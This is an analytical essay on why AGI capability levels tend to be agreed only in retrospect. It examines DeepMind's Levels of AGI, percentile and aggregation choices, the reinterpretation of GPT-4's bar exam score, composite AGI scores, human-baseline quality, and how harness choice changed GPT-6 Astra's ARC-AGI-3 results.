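# Why AGI Capability Levels Tend to Be Agreed Only in Retrospect

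## What are AGI levels, and what does it mean to recognise one in retrospect?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count and on which humans set the standard. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives two definitions in its briefing *AGI*. The briefing opens with the common one, a system that matches or exceeds human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The rest of it uses a stricter one, AI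 that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

A capability level is one step on a scale that ranks AI systems by how well and how broadly they perform. Such scales replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with the question of how far along it is. OpenAI has used a scale of five levels, each a kind of role. *OpenAI DevDay 2024* (meshkatshb, 2024), a set of notes on the company's developer conference, lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Other scales compare a system with people, and the best known of these comes from Google DeepMind.

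### The Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) models its scale on the car industry's standard levels of driving automation. The paper first circulated in 2023 and was revised in September 2025. Its scale has two dimensions, performance (depth), which is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance. A chess program can therefore rank very high on the narrow side of the scale without ranking at all on the general side.

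| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems (2023 placing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
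| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Below these is level 0, for tools without AI, such as a calculator. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The percentiles for levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people who are fluent and literate in English. This group is the reference population, and a system's percentile depends heavily on who is in it.

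Assigning a level to a general system requires an aggregation rule, which turns its results on many tasks into one level. Morris and colleagues set a minimum that the system must meet on most tasks. A system is Competent AGI if it reaches at least the 50th percentile on a large enough share of a broad set of cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some of them. Expert AGI requires the 90th percentile and Exceptional AGI the 99th. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong to the set or what share of them is enough. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also uneven across tasks and nobody denies that they have general intelligence. The levels are therefore exact for a single task but not for a whole system, and Morris and colleagues say that unambiguous classification will need a standard benchmark, which they do not supply.

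The last column of the table dates from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. They therefore placed the chatbots at level 1. The 2025 revision renamed a level but did not update that assessment, so "none" beside the higher levels does not describe the systems of 2026.

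### People who looked back, or ahead to looking back

Other writers had already called the same chatbots AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they argued that the most important parts of AGI were in place, and that people would recognise this decades later. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that they said is now recognised as "the first true general-purpose electronic computer". ENIAC could follow sequential, looping and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked. Speed, memory, reliability and ease of use came later. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, Norvig wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has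 arrived". He compared this to powered flight, which arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903 when people still had much to learn about aviation.

The comparison is good support for the claim that generality can come before quality, but weaker support for the claim about hindsight. The essay contains no evidence of what engineers in 1945 thought they had built, so it does not show that recognition was slow. A general-purpose computer is also easier to recognise than general intelligence. An engineer can inspect a machine to find out whether it can run loops and conditional instructions, but general intelligence has no comparable property that all sides accept. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves recommend a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes or no.

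Morris and colleagues replied to the essay that generality has to come with performance, and that a model that can attempt mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They placed the essay's definition of AGI at the Emerging level of their own scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which level should be called AGI. Some of it is about the facts, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that the models performed competently at nearly any information task that people can pose in words and score, while Morris and colleagues saw competence in only a few.

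Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a looser version of the retrospective claim. According to Windows Central, he said on the Big Technology Podcast that he regretted that nobody had defined AGI, and he proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by". He described a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people think AGI exists, which implies that it has no specific arrival date.

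At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, imagined people asking a couple of years later when AGI was created. He expected the answer to be "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces.

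Brockman was presenting a product, which is a reason for caution. He also ran together two statements. The first, "I think we're there", is about the present, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays it from the Washington Post. The second is a forecast of what people will say in a few years, and they could say it, or decline to, for poor reasons. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he named no definition, test or threshold, and adds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

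People who look back do not yet agree on when AGI arrived. hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!* discusses a newsletter by the novelist Robin Sloan, who dates AGI to GPT-3, a 2020 model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose the chatbots of 2023, and Brockman leans towards 2026. Hindsight may eventually narrow this six-year range.

### Late evidence, late effects, late agreement

To say that an AGI level is recognised only in retrospect can mean that the evidence comes late, that the effects that define the level come late, or that people take a long time to agree on evidence they already have. A fact that supports one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

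It is fairly easy to show that a system has not reached an AGI level. As Morris and colleagues observe, testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that a system has reached the level is much harder, because nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could perform. They therefore propose a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system that passes most of the tasks, including the new ones, can count as having reached the level for practical purposes, since any failures that remain hidden are probably too odd to matter. Confirming this assumption takes time, because support for it grows as testers repeatedly try and fail to disprove it.

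The way people use a system can also give a misleading picture of what it can do. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was an Expert narrow system, but that it might only be Competent in practice because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or extra computation to bring out what a model can do, and a weak result from ordinary users may reflect poor elicitation.

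The claim that evidence for a level comes late would be stronger if months of wide use regularly overturned the levels that careful testing had supported before release. It would be weaker if a set of tests fixed in advance assigned levels that held up over years of use. Even one such set of tests would badly damage the stronger version of the claim, that no test before release could ever be enough. The weaker version would survive in part, because evidence would then come late only where developers had tested too little, and they could shorten the wait by testing more.

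The delay can also come from the definition itself, when AGI is defined by its later effects. METR lists several such definitions, including $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP, along with the related concept of transformative AI, which requires a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. Under this type of definition, no model is AGI on the day its developer finishes it, whatever it can do, and a better test wouldn't help because the effects haven't happened yet. OpenAI's charter is harder to classify. To "outperform humans" at work could be an ability, but Morris and colleagues read the emphasis on economic value as implying that someone has to deploy the system first.

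They reject that condition. One of their six principles for defining AGI is to consider a system's potential rather than its deployment, so demonstrating that it can do the tasks should be enough. They argue that law, ethics or public resistance may keep a capable system off the market. Suppose a government bans a system that could do the work of most accountants, programmers and lawyers. If AGI were defined by its effects, the ban would decide whether the system is AGI, which seems wrong if the word is supposed to describe the system. Such a definition could also wrongly count a narrow product as AGI because it sells extremely well.

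No experiment can settle this dispute, because both sides might accept every fact about the banned system. The answer depends on what the word is used for. Someone forecasting tax revenue has good reason to wait for effects, but an engineer deciding how securely to store a model needs to know what it can do now. Some people who speak of effects mean only that effects are the best sign of ability. They are making a claim about late evidence, and the same checks apply to it.

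Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were mainly concerned with late agreement. They thought the important facts were already available in 2023, and gave four reasons why most commentators would not draw the conclusion: healthy scepticism about the metrics, commitment to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep something special for humans or biology, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first reason concerns the evidence. They also distinguished empirical critics, who doubt that a method will work but accept it when a system passes a well-constructed test, from prescriptive critics, who in addition require the system to be built in a particular way, such as with explicit symbols. No test score will satisfy a prescriptive critic, so if many critics are of this kind, disagreement can continue however much testing is done.

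The academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks have since argued something similar in *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that artificial systems with general intelligence exist by reasonable standards, once people clear up some confusions and compare machines with humans fairly.

This explanation of dissent assumes that the dissenters are wrong. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, argued instead that the enthusiasts had lowered the bar, and called the ENIAC essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had already said in 2022 what would impress him. He proposed five tasks, which Morris and colleagues list: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free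 program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Cooking may be too demanding a test for a system without a body, but critics who name their conditions in advance can be held to them. If such critics changed their minds when systems met those conditions, agreement would have been slow because the evidence was slow to arrive.

The claim that agreement comes late would have strong support if people who shared a definition and accepted the same results disagreed for years, then agreed without any new results. Disagreement between people with different definitions is much weaker evidence, because they may be answering different questions.

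The time between a system reaching a level and general agreement that it did is the recognition lag. It has two parts:

lag = (time until sufficient evidence exists) + (further time until people agree)

Late evidence lengthens the first part of the lag, and late agreement lengthens the second. Defining a level by its effects moves the starting point, because a system then reaches the level later, and the lag may even shrink. So nobody can measure a recognition lag without first choosing a definition. The lag had already lasted about three years when Astra appeared if we accept Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's date, and six years if we accept Sloan's. If no system has yet reached the level, the lag has not begun. Claims can also come too early. Marcus recalls that Altman announced in September 2023, perhaps in jest, that AGI had been "achieved internally", and took it back within hours.

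### Levels that describe and levels that trigger

How much a lag in recognising a level matters depends on what people do with the level. Morris and colleagues built theirs mainly to give researchers, users and policymakers a common vocabulary, and their levels don't oblige anyone to act. They do connect levels with risks. They expect job displacement around Expert AGI, and they think many of the concerns about catastrophic loss of control are most likely to emerge at the two highest levels. But they treat autonomy as a separate choice, so a developer might have an AGI and still decide to use it only as a tool.

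Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a different kind of scale at about the same time. According to Morris and colleagues, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy adapted the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle pathogens. Each AI Safety Level pairs dangerous capabilities with the containment and deployment measures they require. Such a level is a precautionary trigger, a finding that obliges a developer or government to add safeguards before harm occurs.

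OpenAI's launch of Astra involved both kinds of level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide for themselves whether the model was AGI, and neither Axios nor Forlini mentions any safeguard that depended on their answer. OpenAI made the cybersecurity judgement itself, under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to risks. The framework has a "critical" threshold for models that can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, OpenAI determined that Astra's abilities could reach that threshold and slowed the release to add safety testing before any customer had the model. It then limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, and Forlini adds that the version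 for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

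## What would show that a system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults?

On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a general system reaches the Competent, Expert or Exceptional level by scoring high enough on enough tasks. If pᵢ is the system's percentile on task i among adults who have the skill, the system reaches a level when

(number of tasks with pᵢ ≥ t) ÷ (number of tasks) ≥ q

where t is 50 for Competent, 90 for Expert and 99 for Exceptional, and q is the share of tasks that the system must pass.

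Morris and colleagues set the percentile a system must reach, but not the share of tasks on which it must reach it or which tasks to include. They mention a 90% rule as an example but don't adopt it. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Their candidates are metacognitive tasks, which test how well a system monitors and directs its own thinking, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people believe. A system that did most office work very well but couldn't tell when it needed help might count as Competent AGI if these tasks were optional but not if they were compulsory.

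"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and says the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, it suggests a comparison with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to allow the car on the road, but it ties the level to whatever technology people have at the time. If accountants may use the previous year's AI models during the test, the median accountant's score will rise as models improve, and an older system could lose its level without getting worse.

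*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning unless it specifies the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" does not specify these, because people differ widely and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. The paper also offers a proof that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. For a rule that counts the share of tasks passed, this matters mainly near the threshold. If 1% of the tasks change, the share passed can change by at most one percentage point, so a system that passes 97% of tasks would keep its level under a 90% rule. The requirement to state the tasks and conditions is harder to avoid, and the rule for Competent AGI does not yet meet it.

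### Which adults?

Suppose that a fifth of adults can read a balance sheet, and that all of them do better on a test of this skill than everyone who lacks it. The median skilled adult outperforms the 80% of adults who lack the skill and half of the remaining 20%. That puts the skilled median at the 90th percentile of all adults. More generally, if a share s of adults has the skill, then

percentile among all adults = 100 × (1 − s) + s × (percentile among skilled adults)

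If one fifth of adults have the skill (s = 0.2), the thresholds for Competent, Expert and Exceptional correspond to the 90th, 98th and 99.8th percentiles of all adults. If four fifths have it, the skilled median is only the 60th percentile of all adults, and if one in a hundred has it, the skilled median is the 99.5th. The choice of reference population therefore matters most for rare skills, including most of the professional skills people have in mind when they discuss AI and work. On real tests, some untrained people outperform some trained ones, which narrows the gap between a score's percentile among skilled adults and its percentile among all adults.

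A system at the median of all adults would score lower on the balance sheet test than every adult who can read a balance sheet, so it would be useless to anyone who needed that work done, even though it could accurately be called average.

GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam that many American states use, shows how much a percentile can depend on the comparison group. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced a score in the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 but compared it with the scores of different people.

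The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez found a likely source in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the test, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for a similar exam. Its February chart puts GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile, but most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeat candidates score much lower than first-time candidates, so the same score ranks higher in February than in July.

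| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for February and July come from the Illinois charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve, took their average from official data, and inferred the spread of whole-exam scores from New York's pass rate. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That excludes about 31% of first-time candidates, so GPT-4's 62nd percentile among all first-time candidates becomes (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31), or the 45th percentile among those who passed. The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but its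 results section and tables give the 45th, and in its conversion table the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

On Morris and colleagues' scale, GPT-4's score of 298 would be just short of Expert against the February candidates, Competent against the July candidates, and below Competent against those who passed. Their definition doesn't clearly pick one of these groups. In their example of an English writing test, the comparison group is everyone who is literate and fluent. The equivalent for law could be everyone with legal training, or only people with a licence. If only people who passed the exam count as skilled, the comparison leaves out the weakest candidates, and a higher pass mark would lower GPT-4's percentile further. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer has good reason to prefer the comparison with people who passed. Someone studying how quickly models improve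 might prefer to compare them with all candidates, since that group doesn't depend on where a state sets its pass mark.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. His estimates depend on a normal curve and on an Illinois exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam. However, the direction of his correction would hold without either, because it follows from who sits the exam in February. GPT-3.5, the previous model, was at about the 2nd percentile or lower against all four comparison groups, so people who disagreed about whether GPT-4 was Competent at this exam could still agree that it was a huge improvement.

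Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice result, but found that the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported neither a formal rubric nor training in grading the exam. Better prompts raised the share of correct multiple-choice answers from 70.9% to 79.5%. Among people who passed, that moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd, so how a model is prompted can matter as much as whom it is compared with. Even with a perfectly chosen group of lawyers, the comparison would only cover performance on the exam, and lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions.

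### From many tasks to one level

Suppose testers have settled all of this for ten families of tasks, and a system's percentiles among skilled adults are 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 10. Current models tend to have uneven profiles like this one. Whether the system is Competent AGI depends on the rule for combining the ten results.

| Rule for Competent AGI | Result | Does the system qualify? |
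|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile of at least 50 | 65.7 | yes |
| At least the 50th percentile on more than half of the families | 7 of 10 | yes |
| At least the 50th percentile on 90% of the families | 7 of 10, and it needs 9 | no |
| At least the 50th percentile on every family | the lowest is the 10th | no |

This system reaches the 50th percentile on seven of ten tasks, so it would be Competent if "most tasks" had its ordinary meaning. But Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, and any share above 70% would exclude it. Under a 90% rule, the system's rating would depend only on its second-lowest result, the 30th percentile, no matter how well it did on its best tasks.

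A developer who reports the mean, by contrast, has an incentive to improve what the model already does well. Raising the five best results to the 99th percentile would lift the mean from 65.7 to 71, but the system would still reach the median on only seven families. Raising the 45 and the 30 to 50 would lift the mean only to 68.2, but the system would then reach the median on nine families and satisfy the 90% rule.

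The count also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. If they split the best family into three and the system did equally well on each part, the same system would pass nine of twelve families, or 75%. If they split the worst family into three instead, it would pass seven of twelve, or 58%. A system that passes most families could still fail if testers make some tasks compulsory. If the family at the 10th percentile is learning new skills, and testers decide that no system can be general without it, the system fails regardless of its other nine results.

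The effect of these choices also depends on the reference population. Suppose that a fifth of adults have each of the ten skills, as in the balance sheet example. The system's worst result, the 10th percentile among skilled adults, is the 82nd percentile among all adults. Measured against all adults, the system is therefore above the median on every family and passes the strictest rule in the table. Two people could accept all ten results and still disagree about whether the system is Competent AGI. One could say it is because it outperforms most adults on every family, and the other could say it isn't because it does worse than most skilled adults on three.

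The argument for judging a system by its weakest task is good when a job consists of many tasks that depend on one another. A system that researches, writes and checks a report will produce a bad report if it cannot check its work, however well it writes. The argument is weaker for separate tasks, because a user can give the system the work it is good at and do the rest themselves.

Most people in the comparison group would also fail a weakest-task rule set at the median. If abilities on the ten families were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and about one in a hundred on at least nine. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true shares would be higher, but a person who passed would still be more capable than the average member of the group, and so would a system that passed.

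### A score for the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without percentiles, as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each of the list's ten domains is worth 10 points, which a system earns by solving tasks adapted from tests for people, and a total of 100% means AGI. Marcus, who in 2023 accused enthusiasts of lowering the bar, is a co-author, so at least one prominent sceptic has endorsed a standard in advance.

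| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points, not that it outperformed 57% of educated adults. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks nearly every adult can do, such as remembering what a user discussed yesterday or what was on a grocery list. GPT-5 came out about a year before Astra, so its total is weak evidence of how capable the systems of late 2026 are.

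The published total averages the domains, so strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in memory. But the definition of AGI requires a score of 100%, which means full marks in every domain. This may be stricter than Hendrycks and colleagues intend. They say they want to capture abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. Yet calculus is worth two points, so a well-educated adult who has forgotten all of it would score at most 98%, and a pass mark of 100% may therefore require that combined knowledge.

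Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. Human abilities depend on each other, Fourati argues, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. A system that completely lacks one of them should not be able to hide this behind high marks elsewhere. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary mean of the domain scores s₁ to sₙ with a family of means:

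AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. It gives the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the result approaches the weakest score as p falls without limit. Fourati worked from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the current figure. The same domain scores gave 50% at p = 0.5, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

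The lower numbers are less precise than they look because they depend on how the formula treats a zero. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive constant, and the 16% depends on the size of that constant. If GPT-5's memory storage score were set to 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39%. The geometric mean is also sensitive to improvements near zero. Raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary mean, but it would lift the geometric mean above 50%.

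Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. But agreement with one test is weak evidence that the figure measures general intelligence, particularly when the measure is also supposed to cover memory, hearing and speed. The calculations are better evidence that people who accept all ten domain scores can still place GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way or at zero, depending on how much they let its strengths compensate for its weaknesses.

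### Google DeepMind's second attempt

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published another way to compare systems with people in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who helped propose the Levels of AGI, also worked on this paper. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

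The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. Next, the testers give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to get a human baseline. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

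Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, whether or not they have the skill being tested. Including unskilled adults changes little for basic faculties such as attention, because nearly everyone has them and the share s in the balance sheet formula is close to 1. The difference is large for specialist knowledge of law or medicine, which the framework places under memory. A system could outperform most adults in the sample on legal questions and still be far below the median lawyer.

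Burnell and colleagues aggregate results more strictly than Morris and colleagues do in Levels of AGI, looking at all ten faculties rather than asking for most tasks. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work. They describe a stronger pattern as being above the median on all ten, and a much stronger one as reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Within a faculty, though, the simplest method they suggest is to combine the task scores. A system could then make up for a poor memory of events with an excellent memory for facts, so some of the compensation that Fourati objects to may return within faculties.

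Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be different people each time. Someone who is poor at reasoning may be excellent at reading social situations, and a system just above the median would outperform that person only at reasoning. The system could therefore match far fewer than half the people on all ten faculties. The problem is smaller at the 99th percentile, where at most 1% of the sample can be ahead of the system on each faculty. At most 10% can then be ahead on at least one, so the system matches at least 90% of the sample on all ten.

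Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, even though this makes the result depend on the harness. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures search skill rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues ask that the people in the sample have the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

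So far this is a plan for measurement. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a platform for data scientists. Even a complete set would not show how weakness in a faculty affects real tasks. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish this, and that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the work it will do.

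### The quality of human baselines

All of these percentiles require good data on people, but Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. One difficulty is the number of people needed. If a system outperforms half of a random sample of n people, the margin of error on its percentile is roughly ±100 ÷ √n percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence. With 25 people the margin is ±20 points, so a system that appears to be at the median could be anywhere from the 30th to the 70th percentile. With 100 people it is ±10 points, and with 1,000 it is about ±3.

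Small samples are even less useful at the top of the scale. A system whose true percentile is the 90th has about a 12% chance of outperforming everyone in a sample of 20, and so looking as good as a system at the 99th. In a sample of 100, a system at the 97th percentile would outperform everyone about one time in twenty. Testers who want to tell Expert from Exceptional performance in medicine or engineering therefore need many specialists for each task, and specialists' time is expensive.

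A larger sample does not help if it contains the wrong people. Doubling the number of February bar exam candidates would have given a more precise percentile, but still one measured against an unusually weak group. Motivation can also distort the comparison. Bar candidates have spent months preparing and have a career at stake, while a volunteer paid a small fee to answer a hundred puzzles may stop trying halfway through. If a system outperforms that volunteer, the volunteer's lack of effort may explain the result more than the system's reasoning does.

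A review of a related practice gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers handle such details well. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers from language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025 in which people judged text. Of these, 15% did not report how many samples the judges assessed, and 23% did not report the number of judges. Only 9% reported statistical metrics. None used power analysis, a standard calculation of how large a study must be to detect a difference of a given size. Reported sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. Of the papers with more than one judge, only about half reported how far the judges agreed.

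This is only indirect evidence about human baselines, because judging a text is different from taking a test. The people who run baseline studies may be more careful. But a percentile depends on some of the same basic facts, including how many people took part, and without them a reader cannot tell whether a system reported at the median actually performs at that level.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to supply much of this information. A report should give the number of people in the baseline, their field of expertise if it calls them experts, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer an alternative.

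Under the standard, the average human score is an acceptable summary without further justification. The average is often enough to show whether a model does better than a typical expert, but it does not give the model's percentile. If the experts average 60% and the model scores 70%, the model could be ahead of nearly all of them or, if a few very low scores lowered the average, behind most of them. A reader needs the distribution of individual scores to place a system at the 50th or 90th percentile of skilled adults.

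## Why do tests leave the level in dispute?

Even if testers knew exactly how every skilled adult would perform on a task, they would still need the system's own score to find its percentile. That score depends on how they run the test and what they count as a success. Testers who make different choices can therefore place the same system at different levels, even when they agree on everything it did.

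### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and then reach the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people took, so it rewards learning quickly as well as finishing.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test or a job. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

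The two harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. A language model keeps nothing from earlier requests unless the harness sends it again. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward the notes it writes, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and, when the conversation grows too long, replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

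OpenAI had studied the effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again after every move. It also could no longer see its older moves, because the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

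ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depends heavily on its reasoning effort setting in the Standard harness, where low effort oddly scored worse than none, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $23,000 against $26,000.

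TNW's headline goes too far, though. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a 55-point gain that the harness cannot explain. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% is misleading because both the model and the harness change. TNW admits that it published this comparison without the caveat. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts both scores side by side in a table, with a footnote about Astra's harness.

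It isn't obvious which harness gives the right score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. The case for the adapter is that OpenAI's own products retain reasoning, and that the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The two sides disagree about whether retained reasoning is part of the system or outside help. Burnell and colleagues, who want to test a system with its built-in tools, would presumably choose the adapter.

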